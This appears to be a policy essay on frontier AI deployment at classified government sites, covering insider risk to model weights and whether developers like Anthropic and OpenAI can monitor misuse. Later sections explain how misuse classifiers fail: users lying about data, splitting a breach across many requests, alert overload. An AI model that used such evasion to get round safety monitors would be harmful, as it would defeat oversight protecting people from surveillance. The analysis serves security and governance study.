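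The 6 host administrators would present a risk of about 0.6% a year. If they keep their access, the total can't fall below that, however honest the developer's engineers are, unless the engineers prevent some of the betrayals. Even replacing all 6 administrators with 10 engineers would increase the risk in this example, because more people would have access. The replacement would reduce the risk only if each engineer's rate were below about 0.06% a year. This comparison is a little unfair to the engineers, because the host would also need 10 people to staff the post in pairs around the clock.

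Nobody knows the true rate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, so the rate cannot be calculated from past cases. The leaks that RAND counted by 2024 evidently did not fit that description. Records of spying and fraud in other fields give only indirect evidence. But the ratio of risk between the arrangements hardly depends on the rate. When each person's risk is small, the total risk is nearly proportional to the number of people, so 16 people present about 1.6 times the risk of 10 whether the rate is 0.1% or 0.01%.

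Staffing hours also make a large difference. If the post needs two people for only 50 hours a week, three employees can in theory cover it, and the annual risk falls to about 0.3%. The customer would then have to wait until morning for some repairs or call someone in. An office that summarises reports could probably accept this, but a military headquarters might not during an operation.

Under two-person control, copying or altering the weights takes two dishonest people instead of one. If each person has a 0.1% chance of betraying their trust in a given year, and people decide independently, the chance that both members of a given pair do so in the same year is one in a million. A team of 10 contains 45 possible pairs, so the chance that at least two of the 10 do so in the same year is about 45 in a million (0.0045%), or roughly once in 22,000 years.

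This is too hopeful, because colleagues' decisions are not independent. They may share a grievance about pay, a political belief or a manager. RAND points out that a foreign agent can hide that role and invent a story to suit the target's views, such as a wish for AI companies to be more open. A story that persuades one employee may well persuade a colleague who joined the company for similar reasons. One employee can also recruit another, which is easier if they share every night shift. RAND also describes cases in which an organisation's leaders approve the access themselves, and two employees who would never steal anything might still both follow an improper order.

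The second person may not need to be disloyal, because approving a colleague's request without reading it also defeats the control. RAND attributes a large share of insider risk to people who mean no harm. Suppose that a dishonest member of the team has a 5% chance of recruiting, deceiving or getting past a partner. The annual risk is then 5% of 1.0%, or about 0.05%. That is 11 times the figure under independence, but still a twentieth of the risk when each person can act alone.

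All of this assumes that the rule applies to everyone with access. If the developer's engineers must work in pairs but the 6 host administrators can act alone, the risk returns to at least 0.6%, and the engineers' procedures achieve very little.

### Advice on limiting access

RAND called reducing the number of people with authorised access to the weights a critical part of protection against insiders, but the experts it interviewed disagreed about how far to go. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number falls to something like "the low tens", while others thought such a cut unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. RAND suggested that restricted software interfaces could ease this disagreement, since more people can safely use a model if few of them can access the weights themselves.

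Even a headcount in the low tens would be small for several government sites. On the invented staffing figures, three sites would need 30 people, not counting anyone at the developer's headquarters. A closed network linking the sites could let one team administer all of them remotely, but each building would still need someone to replace broken parts. RAND recognised that on-premises deployment, where a separate organisation runs the model, needs protection. But it aimed its measures mainly at AI companies, which can't simply order a government customer to close accounts.

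*AI Security Priorities* (2026) ranks insiders among the most significant risks for weight theft and repeats RAND's advice to authorise fewer people to access the weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' main principle for protecting a developer's methods is compartmentalisation, which means giving each person only the information they need. This is another reason to send few engineers to a customer's site, or at least to choose ones who know little beyond the serving software.

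Thiergart and colleagues wrote the most detailed rules for the people who handle weights. They work with the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit named after RAND's fifth security level. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft. Any operation on a protected model's weights would need two authorised people, at least one from the most trusted of five personnel tiers. Two authorised people would also have to be present in protected areas. The draft reproduces NIST's suggestion that organisations consider rotating these duties to make collusion harder. Thiergart and colleagues designed the rules for AI companies' own facilities and expect to revise them, so no government customer has to follow them.

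Two-person rules conflict with the advice to keep numbers low, because they roughly double the staff. In the invented example, the extra people are worth having because they reduce the annual risk from 0.5% for five operators working alone to about 0.05% for 10 working in pairs, even after allowing for recruitment and carelessness. The risk would rise if the site hired the extra five but let everyone keep an account that works without a partner.

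Official American guidance often assumes that the customer or its contractor runs the model. According to Risk and Resilience Hub, the NSA intended *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024) for owners of national security systems and for defence companies that operate AI built by someone else. It tells organisations to apply sound governance to the computing environment before deployment and expects someone to be responsible and accountable for the AI system's cybersecurity. The later guidance on AI data, as Digital Watch summarises it, favours basing access on the sensitivity of the data rather than trusting administrators broadly. A host that followed this advice would not give every system administrator access to the weights by default.

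The Pentagon's cloud rules appear to require two-person control, or dual authorisation, only for secret systems. myctrl.tools' *DoD SRG vRev 5*, an unofficial listing of those rules, includes it at Impact Level 6, the secret level, but not at Levels 4 and 5. Separation of duties, which keeps one person from holding incompatible powers, applies from Level 4 upwards. Even at Level 6, NIST's wording lets each organisation choose which commands need dual authorisation. An organisation could therefore satisfy the rule by requiring two people to change a secret network's firewall, while one administrator could still copy the weights alone.

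NIST has not yet finished guidance that would close this gap. Its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* describes a project to adapt NIST's general catalogue of security controls to AI systems, including their model weights. The project was renamed in October 2026, after an executive order directed federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". NIST plans separate guidance for language models and for AI developers, but the detailed outline it released in January 2026 is for predictive AI. For now, a developer that wants to limit how many host administrators can reach its weights has to negotiate that limit in the contract.

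## Are the developer's cleared employees a smaller insider risk than host staff?

The public evidence doesn't show that either the developer's cleared engineers or the host's staff are the smaller insider risk. Known American spies and leakers have come from government and from contractors in roughly the proportions in which each employs cleared people, and there are serious cases in both groups. A developer can reasonably feel safer with its own engineers around the weights, because it chose them, it pays them, and a leak would hurt the company they work for. A government can feel much the same about its own administrators. The workforces do seem to differ in what an insider could offer a thief and in how likely the employer is to notice.

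### Offenders by employer

PERSEREC, a Pentagon research centre for personnel security, keeps a database of Americans who committed espionage or related crimes. Its fourth report covers 209 people between 1947 and 2015. The cases include classic spying, leaks to the press, economic espionage, export control violations and work as an undeclared agent of a foreign government.

The 67 people who began offending between 1990 and 2015 are the most relevant here. Of these, 16 were in the military, 15 were civil servants and 14 worked for government contractors. Another 20 had jobs unrelated to their offences, and the employment of the last 2 is unknown. Contractor employees were therefore 31% of the 45 people who worked for the government or a contractor.

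The percentage means little without the number of cleared people that contractors employ. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the clearance system, published counts for October 2015 in its *2015 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations*. That date is close to the end of the period that PERSEREC studied.

| Employer | Offenders who began in 1990–2015 | Share of offenders | People with access to classified information, October 2015 | Share of people with access |
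|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government, including the military | 31 | 69% | 1,692,754 | 66% |
| Contractors | 14 | 31% | 861,428 | 34% |

Over the 26 years, that is about 1.6 known offenders per 100,000 contractors and 1.8 per 100,000 government personnel. The difference is much too small to show that either group poses less risk.

The result depends partly on who counts as cleared. ODNI also lists about 1.4 million people who were eligible for access but did not currently have it, nearly all of them in government. If they are included, contractors make up less than a quarter of cleared people and begin to look riskier than average. Counting only people with access seems better here, because someone without access has much less to steal. That count still leaves out about 311,000 people whose employer the records did not identify, so contractors' true share could be anywhere from 30% to 41%.

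An OpenAI engineer and a Palantir administrator would both count as contractors in these figures. The figures can therefore help show whether a company's employees are safer than the government's, but not whether a developer's employees are safer than an integrator's. They also don't separate civil servants from soldiers, because ODNI counts the two together.

### How far to trust the comparison

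The sample is very small, with only 14 contractors among 45 offenders. Allowing for chance, the 95% confidence interval for contractors' share of offenders runs from about 20% to 46%. A contractor might therefore have been anywhere from half as likely to about 1.7 times as likely to offend as a government employee. In the invented staffing example, replacing 6 host administrators with 10 developer engineers reduced the risk only if each engineer's rate of betrayal was below 60% of an administrator's. The historical record is consistent with the engineers' rate being that low, but also with it being higher than the administrators'.

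The two sets of figures also don't cover quite the same people. ODNI counts only people with clearances, but 29 of the 67 recent offenders had none when they began. Only 22 of the 67 had unrelated or unknown jobs, so at least 7 of the 29 without clearances were among the 45 government and contractor employees.

Contractors made up 11% of the offenders who began in the 1980s and 21% of those who began later. PERSEREC thinks this probably reflects the government's hiring of contractors after the attacks of 11 September 2001, in which case each contractor was no riskier than before. This is hard to check, because the 2012 count of cleared people was only the third official one ever made, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Number of Security Cleared Personnel Grew in 2012*. The Project On Government Oversight's *Government Security Clearances Continue to Drop* criticized ODNI's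 report for fiscal 2016 for leaving out the split between employees and contractors. ODNI's *Fiscal Year 2019 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* (2020) includes the split again. It shows that the number of contractors with access grew by about 10% in the four years to October 2019, while the number of government employees with access hardly changed.

The age at which people start offending has changed too. More than half of those who began in the 1980s were under 30, compared with 16% of those who began after 1990. Because the profile of offenders can change this much in a decade, it is a weak guide to AI engineers in 2026.

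Undetected offenders are the hardest problem for this comparison. Ana Belen Montes, a civil servant at the Defense Intelligence Agency, passed information to Cuba for 17 years before the FBI arrested her in 2001. Marta Velazquez, who recruited Montes, began working for Cuba in 1983 and held posts at several federal agencies, but her case became public only in 2013. Someone who began spying in 2014 could easily still be doing it. Undetected offenders distort the comparison only if one kind of employer catches a larger share of its offenders than the other, which might well be true. A company that suspects an employee may prefer to dismiss them quietly rather than see them tried, and they would then never enter the database.

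People also change employers. Benjamin Bishop gave defence secrets, including nuclear war plans, to a Chinese graduate student while working as a contractor at U.S. Pacific Command in Hawaii. He had recently retired from the Army as a lieutenant colonel. The Army had known him for much longer than the contractor had, so it would be odd to blame the contractor for his character.

Despite these faults, the records give some idea of scale. Dividing the 45 known offenders by 26 years and by the 2.55 million people in the table gives about 0.7 per million a year. The staffing example assumed 0.1%, or 1,000 per million. The real risk for someone who runs a frontier model could be far below 1,000 per million, but it is probably far above 0.7, because most cleared people never handle anything that a foreign government would pay them to steal.

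### Five cases

Edward Snowden was a contractor's employee and Jack Teixeira was a serviceman, but they had similar jobs. Snowden worked on the National Security Agency's computer systems, first for Dell and then for Booz Allen Hamilton, and in 2013 he gave journalists a large number of secret documents. Prosecutors charged him that year, and he took refuge in Russia. Teixeira looked after networks for the Massachusetts Air National Guard and posted secrets on Discord, a chat platform. He pleaded guilty in 2024 and was sentenced to 15 years in prison.

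In a model deployment, Snowden would have been integrator staff and Teixeira government staff. Both did technical work that let them see far more than they needed to. An employer can also miss warning signs that its own staff have noticed. An Air Force investigation found that people in Teixeira's unit had known about his suspicious behaviour and had not fully reported it.

The nearest precedent for a developer's employee stealing weights is the case of Peter Williams. He was general manager of Trenchant, a division of the defence company L3Harris that makes hacking tools for the American government and its allies. Over about three years, he stole at least eight components of those tools and sold them to a Russian broker that promised him millions of dollars in cryptocurrency. He pleaded guilty in October 2025 and was sentenced to just over seven years in February 2026. Like weights, the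 stolen software was expensive to create, easy to copy and dangerous in the wrong hands. Williams was a well-paid senior manager with a stake in the firm's reputation, the sort of person a developer might be most inclined to trust.

The brothers Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter worked for Opexus, a company that hosts data and software for federal agencies. In December 2025, prosecutors charged them over the deletion of about 96 government databases, allegedly soon after Opexus fired them that February. A decade earlier, both had pleaded guilty to crimes that included breaking into State Department systems. On the prosecutors' account, Opexus hired the brothers despite a record that should have raised concern, then didn't revoke their access in time. These mistakes aren't unique to hosts, but an integrator that serves dozens of agencies can do a lot of damage by making them.

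The most recent case is at a frontier developer, OpenAI, which found a recording device behind a television in a conference room at its San Francisco offices on 30 September 2026. The FBI arrested an engineer nine days later. The engineer, who had joined the company in July 2025, has pleaded not guilty to one count of secretly recording private talks and will go on trial on 20 January 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*). Prosecutors allege that the engineer had frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, but they have not charged the engineer with espionage. *Lawyer of arrested OpenAI engineer says allegations are 'wholly out of character'* (Forlini, 2026) reports the defence's position, including that a one-way ticket to Saudi Arabia was "prepaid". The engineer left custody in late November (Combs, 2026, *Saudi man suspected of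 spying on OpenAI released on bond*).

OpenAI said it had no indication that the engineer had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). Even a conviction would be only indirect evidence about a cleared team, because the engineer is a Saudi national and the citizenship rule for clearances would probably have kept this person off a classified network.

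These cases are famous because they went badly wrong, so they don't show how often each kind of employee offends. But they make it hard to argue that any employer is immune. DHRA's *Espionage and Other Compromises of National Security 1975-2008*, a Pentagon collection of older cases, also tells security trainers that damaging betrayals "can occur in either government or contractor organizations".

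### What a thief could gain from each workforce

A foreign intelligence service that wants a frontier model and can recruit only one insider would probably find a developer's engineer more useful than a host administrator. The engineer could explain the architecture, the serving software and the faults that come up, while the administrator might know only which files to copy.

But the difference is easy to exaggerate. The serving software must include some description of the architecture to run the model, so a person who copies the weights can often copy the description too. A host administrator who has kept a model running for a year will also have learned a lot about it.

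The engineer's connections to the developer may matter more. A host administrator can usually reach only the models installed at the site, which may be out of date. A developer's engineer might also have an account on the developer's internal systems, or friends at headquarters who work on the next model. Recruiting that engineer could give an adversary access to the company as well as the government facility. The developer can reduce the danger by cutting its field engineers off from its other systems, but that would make it harder for them to get help with difficult faults.

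The engineer's know-how is also valuable without the weights. Of the 62 offenders in PERSEREC's records who held no clearance when they began, 10 relied on their memory of classified information. An engineer could likewise remember a training method long after leaving the company and sell it, which host staff who never learned the method could not do.

Pay probably makes the developer's engineers a somewhat smaller risk than host staff. Frontier developers tend to pay much better than governments, often partly in shares, so their engineers have more to lose and may be less tempted by a modest bribe. Williams's case suggests that good pay does not protect against a large bribe. AI engineers are also in high demand, so they can profit legally from what they know by taking a job with a rival. That option may draw people away from crime, but those who take it still bring the developer's methods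 to a competitor.

Loyalty is more complicated because a deployment puts both the developer's weights and the government secrets in the prompts at risk. A government administrator may be devoted to the agency but indifferent to a company's trade secrets. I expect this to cause carelessness more often than theft. A developer's engineer has the opposite bias, and may also have views about how the model should be used. Snowden objected to surveillance he learned about through his job. An engineer who joined an AI company because of its safety commitments could react similarly to what military users ask the model to do, especially during a public dispute between the company and the Pentagon.

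A malicious insider on the host's staff would have the advantage of knowing the building. Host staff know which cameras work, when the guards change and which rules people ignore, and they attract less attention near the machines than a visiting engineer does. An engineer who spent several years at the same site would learn these things too. The developer could rotate its staff to prevent this, but it would then have to train and clear more people.

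Turnover is a risk for every employer, since each departure leaves accounts to close and each arrival gives access to someone new. No public figures seem to compare turnover among cleared AI engineers with that among government administrators. A developer that loses staff to rivals may have more departures to handle, while a government site that depends on an integrator may have many at once when the contract goes to another company.

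### Screening before and after the clearance

The government's checks do little to distinguish the developer's cleared employees from host staff. GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), a report by Congress's auditors, describes a single process for federal employees, military personnel and contractors. Once cleared, they undergo continuous vetting, which means automated checks of public and government records for new problems such as an arrest.

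ODNI's report for fiscal 2019 has separate charts for contractors and government employees in the intelligence agencies, but the published copy has the percentages removed, so it doesn't show which group fails this process more often. ODNI's report for 2015 gives rates for individual agencies. The CIA denied 8.5% of initial applicants, and the FBI denied 0.1%. Much of that gap comes from how rejections are counted, because the FBI can reject unsuitable people before their cases reach the clearance stage. A low denial rate is therefore poor evidence of lax screening, and the same would be true for a developer that rejected doubtful candidates before sponsoring them.

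Clearances also rely on people to report on themselves. Bishop had to disclose contacts with foreign nationals, but he reported the graduate student under a masculine version of her name. A colleague might have caught that, but an automated search of court and credit records would have had little chance of doing so.

Employers can help detect insider threats because they see who comes in at odd hours, who asks about systems outside their work, and who has just lost a promotion. According to the criminal complaint in the OpenAI case, the engineer had been near the conference room about six times in a month without authority to enter it, and had used a workplace tool to look up meeting rooms and their calendars. The room had no camera until after the company found the device. OpenAI then used its own models to work out where the device had come from, and went to the FBI. If the allegations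 are true, the company missed some early signs but investigated quickly once it found the device.

OpenAI could do this because it controlled the offices and the records. If it sent engineers to a government site, the customer would hold most of the useful evidence, such as door records, network logs and the impressions of people who work nearby. The developer would then know less than the host about its own employees' working days. This problem is smaller for host staff, because their employer or its customer usually runs the building.

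Continuous vetting can further split information about an employee between the government and the employer. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for cleared workers, reported that DCSA, the Pentagon's vetting agency, had about 984,000 industry enrolments in its system, roughly a quarter of the total. Company representatives told DCSA that the agency sometimes contacts an employee about an alert before telling the company's security officer. They also had no reliable timetable for resolving alerts, and some of the employees involved were still working in trusted positions. A developer might therefore keep an engineer working on a classified server for months without knowing that the government had an unresolved alert about them.

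The backlog makes this more likely. The Performance Accountability Council, which is in charge of reforming the vetting system, reports in its *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* that alerts needing further investigation rose from 9,000 to 27,000 in one quarter of 2026. The council is still replacing the current version of continuous vetting and expects to move to the next one in fiscal 2028.

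### Waiting times and the supply of cleared engineers

Companies waited an average of 243 days for an employee's first Top Secret clearance, according to ClearanceJobs: 20 days to begin the case, 97 to investigate and 126 to reach a decision. A Secret clearance took 197 days. These averages cover all cases, while older official figures usually covered only the fastest 90%, so comparing them isn't enough to establish that waits have grown.

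The Performance Accountability Council reported a much better trend, with investigations for the highest-risk positions, including those that need Top Secret clearances, falling from 157 days to 60. But that figure covers only the fastest 90% of cases and leaves out the time taken by the decision that follows the investigation. Pending cases also rose from a low of 98,000 in January 2026 to more than 152,000 by the third quarter of the fiscal year. The 243-day figure is more useful for planning a deployment.

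Older statistics on clearance times are somewhat suspect. GAO checked timeliness data from seven agencies and found that 86% of the figures were wrong, a third of them by 20% or more. Much of the data that Congress and the public saw between 2020 and 2024 understated how long clearances took. In other work, GAO found that average times for initial Top Secret clearances rose between fiscal 2022 and 2025.

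Government employers also wait for clearances. DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*, reported that in September 2026 the federal cybersecurity agency had about 250 prospective hires in this position while it was trying to rebuild after staff cuts the year before. An agency that hired new staff to run a frontier model could face the same delay as a developer. An established agency with cleared administrators could start sooner, though the administrators would need to learn the model. A new AI company would also need a facility clearance, which took Anthropic 18 months.

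The Performance Accountability Council estimates that about 80% of workers going through vetting can start work before it is complete, after a preliminary decision based on partial checks such as fingerprints and a clean application form. That decision doesn't necessarily entitle them to use a secret network, but a site that gave them access to the model weights would be relying on people the government had not finished investigating.

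The number of cleared AI engineers is unclear. ODNI's reports sort people by employer and clearance level, not by whether they can keep a large model running. The number is presumably small compared with the 984,000 industry enrolments, because frontier models are new and the citizenship rule excludes many of the people who build them. ClearanceJobs says the industry already competes aggressively for cleared workers of all kinds.

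A staff shortage can increase insider risk even if every engineer is honest and well screened. At the hypothetical site, 10 people share the 336 hours of work that two-person control requires each week. If two of them resign, the other eight, working 36 hours each, can cover only 288. Someone would then be alone with the weights for 48 hours a week, unless the site paid for overtime or shut the system down. Because a new clearance takes 243 days, this could last about eight months. Managers would be under strong pressure to make exceptions to the two-person rule, and such exceptions tend to become routine.

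Hiring someone who already holds a clearance is much faster than clearing someone new. The Performance Accountability Council reports that the War Department takes up to two days to accept someone the government has already vetted at the same level or higher. A developer in a hurry therefore has good reason to recruit from agencies and integrators. An administrator could leave a Pentagon contractor one month and return the next as the developer's cleared engineer, with the same clearance, habits and friends in the building.

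## Who can see and stop misuse of the model?

Ordinary users have the most chances to misuse a deployed model, and they need neither the weights nor an administrator's password to do it. An analyst might use it to trace a former partner, or a commander might order a surveillance project that the developer's contract forbids. The host's staff are well placed to catch the analyst because they keep the logs and know what the job requires. But they work for the commander, whose lawyers may have approved the project, so they are a poor check on it. A developer that wants its limits to bind the customer's leaders needs some way to learn of such a project and stop it.

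### What a developer sees when the host runs the model

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described three layers of protection for the ordinary commercial Claude: training that shapes the model's behavior, safeguards that check for harmful activity and sometimes intervene, and a usage policy that customers agree to. Claude Gov has only part of the second layer, the monitor that can't block requests and whose risk scores Anthropic can't read. Anthropic told the appeals court that once a model is in use on these platforms, the company cannot operate or access any classifiers, the filters that flag forbidden requests.

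The usage policy was also looser than the commercial one. It allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could try to train the model to refuse the banned uses before delivery, but afterward it had only the customer's promise to follow the policy.

The risk scores could still help the host. Someone at the Pentagon or an integrator who reads them might identify the analyst who is tracing a former partner. But the analyst would already have the model's answer, because the monitor can't block it.

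Some early accounts described Anthropic as having more power than this. *A Tale of Three Contracts*, a March 2026 commentary by thezvi that relied partly on private sources, said Anthropic engineers could monitor queries and classifiers could refuse requests outright. The court's August findings, which the government did not dispute, contradict both claims.

Anthropic did apparently hear about one operation. Emil Michael, the Pentagon under secretary, complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in it while talking to a software vendor. The government's evidence doesn't show whether the executive doubted the model's ability, the operation's legality or something else, and Michael identified no attempt to stop it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Pentagon that the company had no objection. The executive can't have learned of the operation by reading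 prompts, and most likely heard about it through conversation among contractors. That is a haphazard way to monitor a customer, and it hurt Anthropic here because Michael listed the executive's question among his reasons for calling the company a risk.

Google employees expected their company to have just as little visibility. In April 2026, more than 600 of them asked it to refuse classified work, The News reported. Their letter argued that Google could not monitor or limit the use of its tools on air-gapped networks, according to The Next Web. Google reached an agreement with the Pentagon that same week. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) relayed a report that Google had agreed to adjust its safety settings when the government asks. If so, Google gave up some control even over settings that a developer can normally decide before delivery.

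In the table, a dash means that the public accounts don't settle the point.

| Arrangement | What the developer can observe | What the developer can prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial Claude | Activity that its safeguards detect | Some harmful uses, as they happen |
| Claude Gov | Neither prompts nor risk scores | Only what it trained the model to refuse before delivery |
| Google's Pentagon agreement | — | Little, if it must adjust safety settings on request |
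| OpenAI's Pentagon agreement | Whatever its classifiers and cleared staff may see; the extent — | Whatever its safety stack blocks; the extent — |

### OpenAI's red lines

OpenAI set three red lines for its Pentagon work: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring. It says that running and updating its own classifiers will let it "independently verify" that nobody crosses them. It argues that other companies have reduced their safeguards and relied mainly on usage policies. OpenAI also has a usage agreement, but adds its safety stack, a cloud-only deployment and cleared staff "in the loop".

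Amodei attacked this arrangement in a 27 February memo to Anthropic's staff that later leaked. According to the district court, he called the "safety layer" in OpenAI's agreement "safety theater" and much of what OpenAI and the Pentagon had announced "straight up lies". The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"* reports that he considered such safeguards "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater" in military use. He argued that a model doesn't have information on whether a person will review its answer, whether the data describes Americans, or whether the data's owners consented to its use, and that a user can often get past a refusal by lying about the data.

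Amodei had just lost the Pentagon's business to OpenAI and gave no visible basis for the percentages. Fortune (2026) reported that he apologised for the memo's tone in March. The memo's technical argument is strong regardless of its tone. Suppose an analyst uploads a table of phone locations and asks which phones left a certain building for the airport. The coordinates may reveal the country, but not the phone owners' nationalities or how the military got the data. A classifier given only the request can't distinguish permitted intelligence work from a breach.

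A user could also spread a breach over many requests. Fortune (2026) reported that experts fear AI can combine scattered facts about a person's location, finances and searches into a full picture of their life. Each request might look harmless, so a classifier that scores one request at a time could pass all of them. To catch this, OpenAI would need to connect requests across days and perhaps across users, which would mean keeping and searching a much larger record of the customer's work.

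OpenAI published its case for layered safeguards the day after Amodei wrote the memo but before it leaked, so the case was not a direct reply, though it is a reasonable answer to part of the charge. A classifier that catches a fifth of violations is better than a usage policy that the developer cannot check, and if OpenAI really controls its classifiers, it has more protection than Anthropic had with Claude Gov. But the layers depend on each other, because if the classifiers miss a breach, the cleared staff may never hear of it, and OpenAI will have no reason to invoke the contract.

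The cloud-only rule is meant to keep the model out of autonomous weapons even if the classifiers fail. thezvi reported Anthropic's view that the rule makes no difference, because the model would run in the cloud anyway. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026), a legal analysis, gives this view some support. It cites a Washington Post report that Claude proposed targets in the Iran campaign through Palantir's Maven, so a model in a data centre can evidently help choose targets. OpenAI's classifiers can't detect whether an officer then examines the list or merely approves it, because that depends on military practice outside their view.

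The safeguards were also unfinished when OpenAI announced them. Days later Connie LaRossa, who leads the company's national security policy, said their terms were "still being negotiated". The Decoder mentions a three-month period to settle the technical details.

### What a cleared engineer would have to see

Someone has to review what the classifiers flag, which could be a lot of work. In an invented example, a command sends 50,000 requests a day, 5 of which cross a red line. The classifier catches 4 of the 5 and wrongly flags 1% of the others, or about 500. That makes 504 alerts a day, of which fewer than 1 in 100 are real. At five minutes each, they take 42 hours to review, so the site needs at least five cleared reviewers working full-time every day. If the classifier blocked requests rather than flagged them, it would refuse about 500 legitimate ones a day, and the command would soon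 want it made less sensitive. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would reduce the daily review to about four and a half hours.

Five minutes is also optimistic. To judge the request about phones, the reviewer would need the full prompt, the source of the data, the purpose of the search and some idea of what happened to the answer. Only the prompt is sure to be in the serving system. The rest may be in another database or known only to the analyst.

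A cleared engineer may see this information only with a need-to-know, and for military operations the person who judges that need will usually work for the customer. Pentagon officials might well decide that an engineer maintaining a classifier needs to see its scores and a few sample prompts, but not where a data set came from. Some secret programmes, possibly including those most likely to approach or cross a red line, also keep their own access lists, which exclude most people with a Top Secret clearance.

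### What the engineer could report

Suppose the engineer sees everything and is convinced that the military has crossed a red line. The engineer still can't describe the evidence to a manager without clearance, however senior, or discuss it on the company's ordinary chat system. Doing so could end their career in classified work and might be a crime.

The engineer may also be able to report to one of the company's cleared senior officials, in an approved room, if that official has a need-to-know. But ending a Pentagon contract is presumably a decision for the chief executive, the lawyers and the board, and the official could not tell those without clearances what the breach was. They would have to take a colleague's word that it had occurred, while the Pentagon denied it.

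OpenAI and the Pentagon could reduce this problem by agreeing in advance on an unclassified message, such as a bare statement that someone had crossed a red line. Even that might disclose too much, because a notice about the domestic surveillance limit would suggest that a surveillance programme existed. Officials could also classify the notice itself. OpenAI's announcement doesn't explain what its cleared staff may tell uncleared managers, which is a serious omission in a system meant to verify anything on the company's behalf.

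The barrier comes from classification, not from military work as such. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reported that the Pentagon approved an OpenAI product for unclassified work in August 2026. In such work, the contract may still impose confidentiality, but an engineer could generally discuss a suspicious request with a manager without first checking the manager's clearance.

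A cleared employee can also generally report suspected illegality to an inspector general, an official who investigates wrongdoing within a department. This is more useful for reporting crimes than for reporting breaches of a developer's red lines. If government lawyers have approved a project that OpenAI's contract arguably forbids, an inspector general may see only a contract dispute.

### What would count as a breach

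The engineer would also need a clear rule to apply. OpenAI has published some of the contract's language, and independent lawyers have found that it leaves a good deal of room for interpretation. Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, points out that the contract defines its limits by reference to existing law and Pentagon policy. The government therefore interprets those limits first, and often alone. Anthropic had reportedly wanted explicit prohibitions that it could enforce itself.

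OpenAI says the contract fixes the surveillance and weapons rules as they stood at signing, so a later change can't loosen them. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* doubts this because contracts don't usually work that way. In his memo, Amodei raised the same concern about weapons, writing that the policy requiring human involvement dates from the Biden administration and that Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, could change it alone.

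A March amendment added that the Pentagon shall not "intentionally" use the system for domestic surveillance. *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense* (Laperruque, 2026) explains how much that word could permit. When the military buys data in bulk, it generally treats any information about Americans as incidental. US Special Operations Command once bought location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If only 1% of them were Americans, the purchase covered 980,000 Americans, and arguably none of them were surveilled intentionally. The government has also long maintained that "surveillance" means collecting information, not searching what it already holds.

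Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, tested the amendment by imagining how an unscrupulous government lawyer would read it. In his example, as reproduced by thezvi, the lawyer asks the model who in Tulsa had a Samsung phone near a certain street on 2 March. The lawyer argues that the search isn't surveillance, because the military already has the data, and isn't "tracking" or "monitoring", because those words imply something that continues over time and this is one question. Carson still thought the amendment was an improvement if both sides acted in good faith, since current law lets intelligence agencies analyse commercial data about Americans freely. EFF, a digital rights group, was more critical and called such qualifiers "weasel words".

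So even an OpenAI engineer who saw the Tulsa query and knew its purpose and the source of the data might not know whether the query was a breach. That could depend on a legal opinion the engineer can't read. Laperruque notes that the executive branch has never published its reasons for thinking that buying commercial data complies with the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches.

The ban on use by intelligence agencies looks easier to check, because OpenAI could compare the list of accounts with the list of permitted organisations. But Laperruque asks what would stop an intelligence agency from having another part of the Pentagon run a task for it. The log would show that request as coming from an authorised user.

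If OpenAI established a breach, its stated remedy would be to terminate the contract. Tillipman objects that by then the military would already have done what the contract forbids. Under ordinary federal contracts, a company usually has to keep working during a dispute and seek money afterwards. But these agreements may belong to a more flexible category in which the company has only the remedies it negotiated. She also cites a Washington Post report that the administration would have used government powers to keep Claude running until it had a replacement, so the military might not let a supplier leave when leaving would matter.

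This is why Tillipman considers the safety stack perhaps the most meaningful protection in OpenAI's agreement. A classifier can block a request before it causes harm. However, the contract also allows "all lawful purposes", and it is unclear which prevails if the stack blocks something lawful. In January Hegseth told the department to use models without usage policy constraints that might limit lawful military work. The protection also seems to depend on the government's willingness to tolerate it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees he hoped good models would keep the government willing to work with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them".

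### Why the customer wants the developer to see less

The information that would help an OpenAI engineer detect misuse would also help a spy. An officer planning a raid might ask the model about tides, a port's guard schedule and a helicopter's range. Anyone who read those prompts together could guess the target and perhaps the date. At the earlier estimate of 504 alerts a day, the developer's reviewers would see hundreds of such prompts daily, nearly all innocent and some very sensitive.

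Some danger remains even when the text is hidden. A sudden rise in requests from one headquarters at night, or a cluster of high risk scores, could reveal that something is about to happen. A reviewer who covers several commands might notice a connection that no single officer is supposed to know about. The Pentagon can reduce this exposure by assigning each reviewer to one command, but reviewers would then be worse at spotting a breach spread across several.

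Officials also worry about how a company will use what it learns. Michael objected to a single question from an executive whose company couldn't read prompts. The Pentagon fears that such questions could become a veto, and a developer that reads prompts daily will have many more of them.

### Would embedded staff speak up?

AI companies' employees have criticised military contracts in public. Fortune (2026) reported that Alex Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher, spent two months trying to prevent Google's agreement and then called its terms "shameful". Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position, and Tillipman credits the wider backlash with forcing OpenAI's March amendment. But these employees were all objecting to contract terms they could discuss openly. An embedded engineer who objected to a particular use couldn't gather signatures, because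 colleagues without access couldn't know what that use was.

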